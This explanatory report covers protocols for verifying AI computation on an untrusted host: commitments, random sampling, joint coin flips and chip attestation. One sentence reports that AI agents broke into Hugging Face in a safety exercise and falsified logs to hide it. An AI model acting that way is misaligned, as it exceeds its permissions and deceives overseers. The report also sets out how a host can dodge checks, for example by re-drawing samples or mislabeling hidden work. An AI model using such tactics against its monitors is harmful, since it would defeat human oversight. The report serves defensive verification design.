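# How parties that distrust each other can verify AI computation run by a host neither trusts

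## The parties, what each one fears, and the tools used to check

Verifying an AI computation means checking that a computer system ran the model its operator claims, on the inputs claimed, and produced the output reported. An inspector with full access could check this directly. The protocols in this field are for cases where nobody will grant that access, because the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) are worth stealing, the inputs are confidential, and the parties who need the computation verified distrust the operator and each other. The literature is young. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 that dealt explicitly with verifying frontier AI. Most published designs have one party that proves and one that checks.

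Suppose two companies, A and B, dispute a contract and agree to let an AI model estimate the damages from their confidential records. A third company, H, runs the model in its own data centre, using weights licensed from a developer, and reports that B owes A four million dollars. B may suspect that H ran a cheaper model than the agreed one, or that A paid H to leave out half of B's records. If the figure had been lower, A would have had similar suspicions about H and B. Neither company can inspect the model and all the records itself, because H won't show them the developer's weights and neither will let the other read its files.

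H is the host, whose machines run the computation, and the developer is the model owner. A and B own the inputs, and they are also the relying parties because both will act on the figure. Each relying party has its own verifier, which is the hardware and software it uses to check H's claims. Papers usually call the host the prover and use "verifier" for the checking party and its equipment together. That usage causes little confusion when there is one checking party, but with two it leaves unclear whose equipment does the checking.

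### Four settings

The same roles combine differently from one application to the next.

| Setting | Host | Model owner | Owner of the inputs | Relying parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states under an AI agreement | One state and its companies | The same side | That side's agencies and customers | The other state or states |
| Auditor and developer | The developer, or a cloud company it rents from | The developer | The auditor, who brings secret tests | The auditor, and anyone who acts on the audit |
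| Cloud service | The cloud company | The cloud company or a separate developer | Each customer | Each customer |
| Pooled private data | Often a separate company or institution | The host or someone else | Both parties | Both parties |

Verification is hardest between rival states. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya imagines an agreement among the United States, China and others that requires approval before any AI system is deployed, even inside the company that built it, and bans certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. Cankaya assumes that the host is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and that the relying party is a similar alliance that hopes to use inspections to steal weights, code and training data. Forbidden use of an approved model is the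 breach Cankaya considers hardest to catch, because nothing is wrong with the software itself. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that states may also hold both roles at once, since each has to demonstrate its own compliance while checking everyone else's.

An auditor and a developer have the same conflict on a smaller scale. The developer will not hand over its weights, and the auditor will not hand over its tests, which may contain sensitive or even classified material and which the developer could train its model to pass. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools, using security features in existing chips. Baker and colleagues, who report the pilot, expect that a capable attacker could break current versions of those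 features.

Cloud customers usually worry that the host has swapped in a different model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) examines whether a client can check a large model's work on an untrusted server with less computing power than running the model would take. It also describes a case where the customer cares as much about the model's history as about its answer, and wants proof that the model in service is the one certified as trained on lawful data.

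The contract dispute belongs to the last setting, and less has been published on it. The closest case Baker and colleagues describe is a chip feature that lets several parties submit encrypted data to one program, which they have all read beforehand, and then signs the result. This allows inputs from several owners, but every owner has to trust the chip.

### Who has asked for this

Demand so far comes more from laboratories and researchers than from governments. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety gathered over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Their report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), highlights proof of which model version is running as both technically feasible and commercially useful, because an evaluation of one version may not hold for a modified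 one. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would tie each output to a specific set of weights. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo already work with frontier developers, though often with few resources and a limited view of how the developers build their models. The report also notes that OpenAI has written about coordinating a slowdown at critical moments. Competitors would be unlikely to agree to a slowdown without evidence about each other's machines.

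The official agenda between the United States and China is more modest. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a meeting due by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither item requires anyone to verify a computation. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident notification at most, and one former US official thought the September results might already be close to the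 most the relationship allows.

VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. A host's records may therefore be wrong even when the host is honest.

### What each party fears, and three goals

A relying party fears that the host swapped the model, altered the output, or secretly did other work on the same machines. Baker and colleagues distinguish false declarations about work the host admits to, which cover the first two fears, from work the host leaves out of its declarations, which is the third. The two require different evidence, because rerunning a declared job may expose a lie about that job but won't reveal undeclared jobs.

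The model owner fears theft of the weights through the checking equipment, and also by the host if the host and owner are separate parties. Owners of inputs fear that their prompts, records or tests will leak, and in the pooled setting, that they will leak directly to an opponent.

The host particularly fears a false accusation. Cankaya observes that the parties cannot tell from a mismatch between a claim and a check whether it was caused by deliberate evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory, or evaluation software that misjudged an odd case. Treating every fault as a breach would soon wreck an agreement, but the parties can't excuse every fault either, because cheats could then claim that their evasions were errors. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it, and to agree in advance on a procedure for deciding whether a fault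 was due to error or malice.

These fears lead to three goals. The checks should catch false claims, pass an honest host, and reveal nothing beyond the agreed result. The problem is hard because the checks must do all three at once. If H published the weights and every record, A and B could expose any lie and clear any honest run, but nothing would stay secret. A verifier that approved everything would reveal nothing and pass every honest host, but it would catch no false claims. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between openness and secrecy the transparency-security trade-off, and regard it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they study.

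A second relying party makes each goal stricter. Each relying party's checks must catch a false claim even if the other relying party is working with the host. An honest host needs protection from a relying party that would gain by reporting a failure. The secrets must stay hidden from A and B even if they pool what they have learned. A design proved secure for one host and one relying party does not automatically have these properties.

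### Why one shared verifier is not enough

It is hard to build a single checking device that everyone trusts, though one would be cheaper. In the first case, the host is one of the rivals, so A runs the machines and B relies on them. If B builds the device, A has to let its opponent's hardware into the room where it keeps its weights. If A builds it, B has little more to rely on than A's word. If they build it together, each needs assurance that the other hasn't hidden anything in it, and there is no accepted method for showing that a complex electronic system has no hidden weakness. Cankaya points to nuclear arms control, where three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

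When the host is a separate third party, the device is no longer in an opponent's building. The closest published proposal to this arrangement is the neutral data centre of Harack and colleagues, a facility under a third state or an international institution that both sides inspect and monitor. They intend it mainly for checking computations done elsewhere, though they also consider running AI development and ordinary model use there. The state where the building stands can still seize the device, and it controls which people and equipment get in. The parties also still have to decide who supplies the shared device. If A supplies it, B has to worry about forged results and about its own inputs; if H supplies it, both A and B do. A commercial supplier might satisfy two companies in a contract dispute, but this is doubtful between states. Cankaya thinks the parties would be unlikely to trust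 a vendor to resist foreign governments or its own.

Alternatively, each relying party can have a verifier that it alone trusts, with both verifiers receiving the same evidence. If a bribe or break-in corrupts one verifier, their results will visibly disagree, whereas a corrupted shared device would give a wrong answer with no sign of a problem. This arrangement puts more equipment near the secrets and requires a way to settle disagreements.

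### Hashes, commitments and nonces

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The widely used function SHA-256 always gives 64 characters. For the word "hello" they begin with 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin with 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

Hashing lets H bind itself to a record without showing it. H computes the record's hash and sends it to A and B as a commitment. If B later demands the record, H must produce it, and B hashes what it receives. If the record has changed since the commitment, the two hashes will differ. Harack and colleagues add that parties wanting extreme assurance could use several hash functions side by side.

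A hash alone protects a short secret poorly. Suppose H commits to only the damages figure, in whole dollars. A could hash every number from zero to ten million on a laptop and see which one matches. To prevent this, H attaches a nonce, a long random number generated for this one use, to the figure before hashing and keeps the nonce secret until it reveals the figure. Verifiers also use nonces to prevent H from preparing its response in advance. B sends H an unpredictable number that H must work into the computation. Cankaya suggests applying such numbers to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output.

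A hash commitment keeps H from changing a record undetected, but it doesn't show that the record is true. H can commit to a false record, so someone still has to check the computation behind it. H could also send A and B different commitments, each matching a different version of events, and both companies' checks would succeed. A and B therefore need to compare their hashes, which they can do without exposing the underlying data.

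### The trusted computing base

When B hashes the revealed record on its own laptop, it relies on the laptop's processor, operating system and hashing program. These make up B's trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for B's conclusion to hold. H's server is outside it, because a false record from the server would fail the comparison. If B instead asked the server whether the record matched, the server would become part of the base, and B would have only H's word for the result. A has its own trusted computing base, which need not share any components with B's. Smaller bases are better because each additional part must be inspected and could be attacked.

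The main tools for checking AI work differ largely in what they require the parties to trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several of them. Protected areas inside a processor are fast, but the user has to trust the chip's maker and its design. Running the job with several providers and refereeing any dispute requires only one honest provider, but a single party cannot check the result alone. Fingerprints taken from a model's internal values require little computation and give statistical confidence. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, and anyone can check them without trusting the hardware. That is the most attractive property for two parties that trust no one in common, but the computation needed to produce the proofs is the obstacle to using them.

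### The covert adversary

No arrangement of these tools stops every possible attack by a state. The more practical designs aim at deterrence, and for that they borrow a model of the attacker from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in "Security Against Covert Adversaries". A covert adversary will cheat, but only if it expects not to be caught. As Cankaya states the condition, the adversary stays honest when

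*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. If swapping the model is worth $10 million to H and exposure would cost it $1 billion, any chance of detection above 1 per cent is enough. An openly hostile attacker can try as often as it likes. A covert one is finished after a single failure, so verifiers can check a random sample of the work and leave the rest alone.

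All three quantities in the formula are hard to estimate. A host that means to cheat will pick the method least likely to be noticed, so *p* is roughly the detection rate of the weakest check, as Baker and colleagues argue, and strong checks elsewhere do not raise it. Attackers can also rehearse on copies of the equipment and use only methods that have worked. Cankaya concedes this but answers that they would still have to defeat every layer at once on every attempt. *C* depends on whether H is blamed for what the checks find. If H can pass off half of all findings as malfunctions, the expected penalty for being caught falls by half and *p* has to double to compensate. *G* is uncertain because nobody has settled how much covert computation would defeat the purpose of a treaty, which Cankaya lists as an open question.

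Deterrence is also weaker against a verifier that steals than against a host that cheats. A host that swaps models usually has to keep doing it to profit, and risks exposure each time, whereas a verifier needs to steal the weights only once. Cankaya sets a correspondingly stricter standard for leaks wherever a verifier's programmable devices handle weights or customer data. A cap on hidden bandwidth may be enough at the host's servers, but even a few leaked bits could matter at those devices.

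## What the host commits to and how random checks test it

Random checks deter a covert host only if it must commit to its account of the work before it learns which parts the verifiers will check. Suppose A and B keep working together after their dispute, and H now answers a million questions a day about their shared contracts, all supposedly with the same licensed model. The damages estimate would be just one of these answers. Neither company can afford to recompute them all, so they can have H commit to every answer and only then pick a few thousand at random for H to justify.

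Cankaya's design for rival states works in this order. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) use the same order in *ReplayAudit* for fine-tuning, where a provider trains an existing model further on a client's data. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) describes how the idea, which is older than both designs, is used in cloud storage, where a client tests whether a server still holds a file by challenging random blocks of it.

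### From commitment to verdict

Both AI designs have a single checking party, so the parts of the following steps that involve A and B together are an extension.

1. Before the service starts, H commits to the model's weights, the code that runs it and the standard settings.
2. For each answer, H stores the input, the output and the settings used, and hashes them with a fresh nonce.
3. At the end of the day H combines the million hashes into one commitment and sends it to A and B, who compare their copies and store them. The data stay with H.
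4. The verifiers draw random record numbers and send them to H as challenges.
5. H delivers the challenged records to the auditing environment, a small isolated facility. There each verifier checks the record against the commitment and recomputes the answer from the input.
6. Only the agreed verdict leaves.

A Merkle tree keeps the commitment in step 3 short. H hashes the million hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a record belongs to the tree, H supplies the record and about 20 hashes, enough to recompute the path up to the root. A change to any record would change the root. Xia and colleagues also link each record's hash to the previous one, which fixes their order.

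Committing requires little computation or data transfer. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, committed to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop. Their protocol sends the full list of hashes, about 67 bytes per item, which would be 67 megabytes a day for H.

Cankaya distinguishes several ways a challenge can go wrong. If H cannot produce the record, or the record doesn't match its hash, H has failed outright. If the record matches but the recomputation gives a different output, H may have lied about the settings or the work, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate. If the verifiers' machines disagree with each other, nothing leaves the facility. A refusal has to count as a failure, as Karamuk and colleagues recommend, because otherwise H could withhold the records that would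 expose it.

H has to keep the plaintext for as long as the verifiers may challenge it. Cankaya considers long storage useful because verifiers can re-examine old records with newer software, so a cheat would have to anticipate what that software might detect. But long storage also creates a growing archive of private material. Baker and colleagues list storing user data as a confidentiality concern in checks on everyday model use.

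### What each record must fix

The commitment has to cover everything that can change the output, or the host could later choose a missing value to suit its claim. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose that the host log which requests it processed together, the versions of the low-level programs on its chips, how it split the model across them, and the random seeds. For training, the commitment has to cover more. Xia and colleagues store the optimiser's internal values, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, because a run restarted without them can take a different course even if the visible weights look plausible.

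Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, and the seed determines those picks. If H chooses the seed, it could run the agreed model on the damages question with a hundred different seeds, keep the run most favourable to A, and commit to that run and its seed. The run would pass a check, because recomputing it from that seed gives the same output. A and B can prevent this by fixing the seed themselves after H has committed to the inputs.

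"The same model" also needs an exact definition. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, point out that a commitment binds H to particular weights, not to a marketing name. Their proofs cover computations on a version of a small language model converted to whole-number arithmetic. On a standard text, the converted version's first choice for the next word fragment matched the original's at about 85 per cent of positions. A contract that named only the original model would leave unclear which version H had to run.

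### The manifest

In Cankaya's design, each hash covers an arbitrary slice of network traffic, so one answer may span several hashes. A hash also does not reveal whether its data are an answer, a software update or part of a training run. The host therefore keeps its own record, called a manifest, of which hashes belong to each object and which computation produced that object.

The private version holds the detail needed for recomputation, such as the input and output text, and may include a condensed copy of the model's activations. H keeps it private until challenged. The public version is optional and contains only broad labels. An entry might label hashes 5,001 to 5,240 as part of an answer and hashes 5,241 to 9,800 as part of a file download. These labels let a verifier direct its challenges at one kind of work.

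Nobody has to trust the manifest, because the auditing environment compares each challenged entry with the committed data. But if the verifier challenged only entries labeled as answers, the host could hide a secret training run by labeling it as a file download. The verifier must therefore challenge some entries under each label.

### Four claims, from weak to strong

The meaning of a successful check depends on the claim H has published. The weakest claim is that a given output came from a given committed model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) builds this claim from signed statements about the model, the input from each of several parties, and the run. B could look for the hash of its full file among the inputs to check that H had not left out half of B's records. The signatures come from attestation, so B would have to trust the hardware that produces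 them.

A stronger claim is that the model is on an agreed list. Cankaya suggests that states might list only models that have passed a standard set of evaluations. If the model is checked against the list inside the auditing environment, the verdict can show that the model is listed without revealing which one it is.

H can go further and claim that everything that left its machines came from declared work. Sampling H's own list cannot establish this because, as Karamuk and colleagues stress, a sample shows the quality of the committed items but not whether the list is complete. The verifiers therefore need a traffic record that H did not compile. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes committing to all traffic and then challenging random outputs. A permitted computation on the recorded inputs must predict each challenged output well. The better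 the prediction, the less room the output has for hidden results. The check therefore sets an upper limit on how much unexplained information could have left, rather than proving that none did.

The strongest claim is that the host ran only permitted kinds of work. This claim covers work whose results never left the building, and checking it requires judging what the work was for, such as whether an approved model was helping with fraud. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that devices at the edge of a data centre prevent the results of hidden work from leaving but do not directly prevent the work itself.

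Publishing a claim gives something away even if every check passes.

| Published claim | About the weights | About the inputs | About volume of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| This output came from this committed model | When the model changes; which model it is, if someone else has a copy to hash | Whether two runs used the same input, if the input's hash stays the same | The number of answers, if each carries a claim |
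| The model is on an agreed list | When a new model joins the list; possibly which one is running | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| All outputs are accounted for | Nothing more | Possibly the length and timing of messages | Total traffic, hour by hour |
| Only permitted kinds of work ran | Whether H is training a new model, if the labels are public | Whether a particular challenged record broke a rule on use | How H divides its machines between kinds of work |

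Adding a fresh nonce to every published hash hides repeated inputs and model changes, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether two answers came from the same model. The host can also report totals instead of details. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes combining low-level receipts into higher-level ones that contain only what the verifier needs. The number of records is harder to hide, because the verifiers must know it to sample the records fairly. For a commercial host, that number may be a good guide to revenue.

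### How many checks are enough

Let *p* now stand for the fraction of records that are false, and *k* for the number of records the verifiers check. One random check misses the falsehoods with probability 1 − *p*. All *k* checks miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If H falsifies 0.1 per cent of its million answers, 1,000 are false. With 3,000 random checks, the chance of missing all of them is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent, so the chance of detecting at least one is about 95 per cent. Cankaya and colleagues give a similar example, in which 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the same rate of falsification. The formula assumes that a verifier could draw the same record twice. Requiring distinct records changes the result by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

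The total number of records does not appear in the formula. If a data centre produced 100 million answers a day with the same 0.1 per cent rate, 100,000 would be false, and each random check would still have a one in a thousand chance of hitting one. The same 3,000 checks would still have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, although they would cover 0.003 per cent of the answers instead of 0.3 per cent. For 95 per cent detection, the verifiers need roughly 3 divided by *p* checks, so if the host cheats a tenth as often, they need ten times as many.

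H could also lower the rate by padding the commitment with trivial but true records. A million of them would halve the rate and reduce the chance that 3,000 checks find a false answer to 78 per cent. A and B should therefore compare the number of records with the number of questions they sent.

The calculation also assumes that a verifier recognises a false record when it recomputes one. If recomputation exposes only half of the false records checked, perhaps because the cheaper model often gives the same answer, the effective rate halves and detection is again 78 per cent.

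### What a sample misses

A single false answer among the million has only a 0.3 per cent chance of being in a sample of 3,000. If the damages estimate were the only answer that mattered, H could falsify it and almost certainly go undetected. With ten false answers, the chance of finding at least one would still be only 3 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent would require checking about 259,000 records. When the number of false answers is fixed, the number of checks needed grows with the size of the data centre. Finding at least one of ten false answers among ten million with the same probability would require about 2.6 million checks.

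A table by Karamuk and colleagues shows that when the number of bad items is fixed, auditors must open more items in a larger collection to have about the same chance of finding one. If ten items are bad and auditors open a tenth of the collection, the chance is 67 per cent for 100 items and 65 per cent for 10,000, but the larger collection requires 1,000 openings instead of 10. A fixed number of checks therefore suffices only if cheating has to grow with the service to be worthwhile. That is true of a host that saves money by using a cheaper model, but not of one that takes a bribe over a single answer.

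Repeated random checks are slow to catch rare falsification. If H falsified one answer every day and the verifiers checked 3,000 answers a day, they would need about 1,000 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of detection. The damages estimate happens only once, so the chance of catching a false one would not build up over time.

When detection is unlikely, penalties have to be very large to deter cheating. Assuming that a host caught cheating also loses its gain, Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a 10 per cent chance of detection deters only if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. At 0.3 per cent, the penalty must be about 332 times the gain. If A paid H $500,000 to skew the estimate, the penalty would have to be about $166 million.

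Some designs also sample within an answer, which further reduces the chance of catching a false computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the host commits to the intermediate values of one run and opens only the positions that a random challenge selects. Lim and Yong divided a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks, always proved the first and last, and drew three of the other 161 at random. A single false chunk among those 161 had a 1.9 per cent chance of being drawn, and better proofs for the drawn chunks would not change that. If H's verifiers drew 3,000 answers and then three chunks of each, they would catch a single false chunk in one answer about once in 18,000 attempts.

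Verifiers can also check suspicious records more often. Xia and colleagues rank training steps by sudden changes in the reported error and by the size of each update, sample heavily from the top, and spread the remaining checks over the rest. In their tests, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. For the same chance of selecting an altered step, the method cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two learning-rate cases and raised it by 38 per cent when none of the skipped updates landed in the top group. They set these audit budgets knowing which steps were false, information a real verifier would not have. The ranking also relies on figures from the provider, who could smooth them.

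The dependable way to verify rare, high-stakes computations is to check every one. A and B know which answer contains the damages estimate, so they can agree beforehand that both verifiers will recompute it in full and randomly sample only the routine questions. This is harder if only the host knows which runs are important, because H could label a critical run as routine, and a random check would probably miss it.

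### Who draws the sample

The challenge that selects which records to check must come from outside, after H has committed, so that H can't predict or influence the draw. Some protocols instead compute the challenge from a hash of H's own commitment, so that nobody has to send one. H could then privately compute which records would be drawn and, if any were false, change one nonce to get a new draw. Lim and Yong measured this attack on a small model at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. With 1,000 false answers and 3,000 checks, H would need about 20 attempts on average to get a draw that missed every false answer.

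H could also register several commitments and later present the one whose random sample exposes the fewest bad items. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a host with ten bad items among 1,000, of which auditors open 100, escapes detection 35 per cent of the time with one commitment and 88 per cent of the time if it can secretly try five. In their protocol, the parties agree on a name for the audit in advance, and several independent servers each accept only one commitment under that name. A relying party asks the servers directly which commitment they hold. If at least one of the servers that party requires is honest, H cannot make a second attempt.

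When there are two relying parties, neither can safely rely on the other's choice of records. Suppose A and B each pick and check 1,500 answers, for a total of 3,000. B may be working with H and may have told H in advance which answers it would pick. A can therefore count only on its own 1,500 choices, which give it a 78 per cent chance of detection instead of 95. B is in the same position. If each picked 3,000 answers, both would have a 95 per cent chance, but H would have to open almost 6,000 records.

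A joint coin flip lets both sides rely on the same 3,000 choices. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) introduced the problem with a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin for the car, though neither would believe the other's report of the result. A and B would start their flip after H has sent its commitment for the day. Each company generates a long random number and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both commitments have arrived, the companies reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes. They then combine the numbers by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. A public formula turns the result into 3,000 record numbers.

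If A chose its number at random, the result is random whatever B chose, because B had to commit before it saw A's number. Even if B told H its number in advance, H would learn nothing about the draw. The same reasoning protects B. Without the commitments, whoever revealed second could pick a number that produced any draw it liked.

The procedure is weakest when A and B reveal their numbers. *Quantum-Secure Coin-Flipping and Applications* (2009) notes that a dishonest party may refuse to open its commitment once it has learned the other's number. If A reveals first, B can work out the draw, see that it would expose H, and claim a technical fault. *Fair Coin Flipping* (2021) explains why tossing again, the obvious response, rewards the party that quit. In the running example, allowing one retry would nearly double H's chance of escaping detection, from 5 to almost 10 per cent. A and B would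 have to agree beforehand that a refusal counts against the side that refuses.

Cankaya and colleagues use this kind of coin flip between a host and one verifier to set fields in network messages that either party could otherwise use to pass secrets. Having two verifiers use it to choose challenges goes beyond their use, but the argument that the result is random still applies.

A public randomness beacon could replace the coin flip. Karamuk and colleagues use a network of independent operators that jointly publishes a new random number every three seconds, and they select the sample with a number published shortly after the commitment. Any number of relying parties can use the same draw, and none of them can spoil it by refusing to reveal a value. But they must trust that any group of colluding operators is too small to predict the number, which two companies might accept more easily than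 two rival states. Karamuk and colleagues have tested the protocol only with servers on a local machine.

With either method, A and B agree only on which answers to check. If A accepted B's word that an answer had passed, B could lie to protect H, so each verifier has to recompute all 3,000. Drawing the answers jointly halves the number of records H must open, compared with each side choosing its own 3,000, but it does not reduce either verifier's computing.

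| Arrangement | Records H opens | Total recomputations | Detection each side can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side picks and checks 1,500 | About 3,000 | 3,000 | 78% |
| Each side picks and checks 3,000 | Almost 6,000 | 6,000 | 95% |
| Both sides check the same 3,000 from a joint draw | 3,000 | 6,000 | 95% |

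## Attested chips and why rivals may reject them

To check 3,000 answers a day, A's verifier and B's verifier must each run the model 3,000 times. With attestation, A and B would check a signature instead of repeating the computation. H runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that should keep its contents safe even from H, and the chip signs a statement of what it loaded. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already have designs in production that use this technology and aim to prove to users that the company cannot see their data (Gloria Z, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, 2026).

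### From start-up to signature

The maker gives every chip its own secret key and issues certificates that tie the chip's signatures back to the maker. H's service would use the key in these steps:

1. A and B each send H a nonce, so that H can't pass off an old statement as a new one.
2. As the protected area starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and combines the hashes into a record called a measurement.
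3. The loaded software hashes the model's weights.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the hash of the weights and the nonces.
5. Each company uses its own software to check that the certificates lead back to the maker, that its nonce is present, and that the hashes match the code and model it agreed to.

Each company then encrypts its records and sends them, and only the software inside the protected area can decrypt them. The chip also encrypts whatever it writes to the separate memory chips, so H sees scrambled data there.

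*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, gives these roles common names. The attester is the machine that produces the signed evidence, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. H's machine is therefore the attester, and A and B are relying parties. However, a RATS verifier can belong to anyone, including the chip maker. If A and B both sent their evidence to the maker's checking service, they would again share one verifier, run by the company whose chip is in question.

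A matching measurement shows that H started the agreed program, but that program may still be harmful. Gloria Z notes that code which forwards everything to another server destroys confidentiality even when the hardware works correctly. A and B therefore have to read the code beforehand, build it themselves and work out what measurement to expect.

### Receipts for single answers

A statement made at start-up covers the service, but A and B want evidence about one damages estimate. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each answer. The receipt contains hashes of the model, the request, the response and the chip's attestation. Software in the protected area signs it with a key created there. The chip must include that key in its attestation, because otherwise the signature would not show that the receipt came from the protected area. The IETF's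 site lists the July 2026 version as work in progress, so AIR is not yet a standard.

Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that a receipt's hashes fix one request and one response but don't show that the model produced that response. To conclude that it did, A and B must trust that the attested program loaded the right weights and recorded its work accurately. The receipt also covers only the central processor. Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which need separate evidence, and Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting a receipt as proof that a GPU was in its protected mode.

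The draft leaves arrangements with several verifiers for later. It has one field for a nonce, which must come from the party checking that the receipt is fresh. In a small extension, A and B could each send H a random number and require the hash of both in that field. Each party would then know that H could not have prepared the receipt before receiving that party's number.

Some receipts prove even less. The IETF's *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (2026), another draft, ties a decision to a request with a signature that verifies under the issuer's published key. If H issued such a receipt, H could not later deny having made the claim, but A and B would still have to trust H that it was true.

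### A design for several distrustful parties

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* comes closer to the contract dispute than most published designs. Several parties who distrust each other send private data to a separate server that none of them trusts, and a language model processes the data inside a protected area. The system was designed for more than one relying party from the start and was tested with up to six. All the parties must trust the same hardware, an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU.

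The protected area produces a chain of signatures.

| Signature | What it binds together | What a relying party can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A hash of the weights, taken once at start-up | The agreed model was loaded |
| Input | A hash of one party's private input | Its own file went in unaltered |
| Answer | The standing instructions to the model, the model and input signatures, and the output | This model gave this output for these inputs |
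| Leak check | The checking model, the answer's signature and the verdict | The answer went through screening |
| Rewrite | The rewriting model, the answer's signature and the new text | The released text is a rewrite of that answer, not a substitute |
| Full scan | A commitment to a set of records, its size and the number read | The model read every record |

Since the answer's signature includes the earlier ones, nobody can replace the model or an input afterwards without breaking the chain of signatures. B may also fear that H left out half of B's records. To check, B publishes a commitment to the full set beforehand, then confirms that the last signature contains the same commitment and the right record count.

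H handles only encrypted inputs and, while they are in the protected area, should not be able to read the weights, the inputs or the output. A and B see hashes of each other's files. The standing instructions can also stay private if their owner publishes a commitment to them. The model always generates the same number of word fragments and discards the padding, because otherwise H could estimate an answer's length from how long it took to generate.

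The design hashes each input without adding a secret nonce, so if A's input were a single price, B could find it by hashing possible prices until one matched, as with the damages figure. The signature does contain a nonce, but it comes from the verifier and only shows freshness. Long contract files are much harder to guess, and including a secret nonce in each hash would prevent this kind of guessing.

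The model's answers can also leak secrets if A may question it about B's records, because A can word its questions to draw them out. In tests of such questions about a private document, two unprotected models revealed protected details every time and a third did so 59 per cent of the time. After extra training and screening by another model, the rates fell to between 1 and 3 per cent. The paper calls this negligible, but an opponent who asked 100 such questions could still expect one to three disclosures. The true rates may be higher, because the tests counted only details that an automated tool had marked as sensitive. The damages estimate avoids most of this risk, since A and B agree on one question and receive one figure.

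On models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, chip attestation added about 0.1 per cent to the running time for questions about a document. Hashing the weights took about a minute and was done only once. In earlier benchmarks, working inside the protected area added less than 7 per cent overhead. Most of the delay comes from preventing leaks. An answer that took 2 to 3 seconds to generate needed another 8.6 seconds for screening, and 29.4 seconds more if the screening model flagged it for rewriting. By comparison, one cryptographic method that keeps the data hidden throughout takes about five minutes for each word fragment.

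Reading every record is also slow. The design reads them all because H could otherwise learn which ones mattered by watching which parts of memory the model used. Compared with looking up only the relevant records, the full scan added 233 per cent to the running time for 10 records and 2,567 per cent for 80. The paper calls the overhead prohibitive for more than 100,000 records.

### Private tests on a private model

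An auditor and a developer can use the same mechanism when the developer won't reveal its weights and the auditor won't reveal its tests. Each encrypts its secret and releases the decryption key only to a protected area whose measurement it has approved. The program in that area runs the tests and outputs only the score, signed together with hashes of the model and the tests. Birkholz and colleagues describe the developer's half of this exchange, in which a manufacturer releases a model only to a device that has passed attestation.

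*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes an earlier proposal of this kind, called attestable audits. It lets outsiders verify that a particular model underwent a particular safety test and that nobody altered the result. The result is tied to a hash of the tested model's weights, so a developer that later changes its model cannot keep using the old result.

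Both sides still have to approve the testing program. The auditor needs to know that the program won't save the tests for the developer to train on, and the developer needs to know that it won't hide pieces of the weights in its output. A two-digit score can hold very little of the weights, but a long transcript of the model's answers can hold much more, so the parties need to agree on the form of the result as well as the code.

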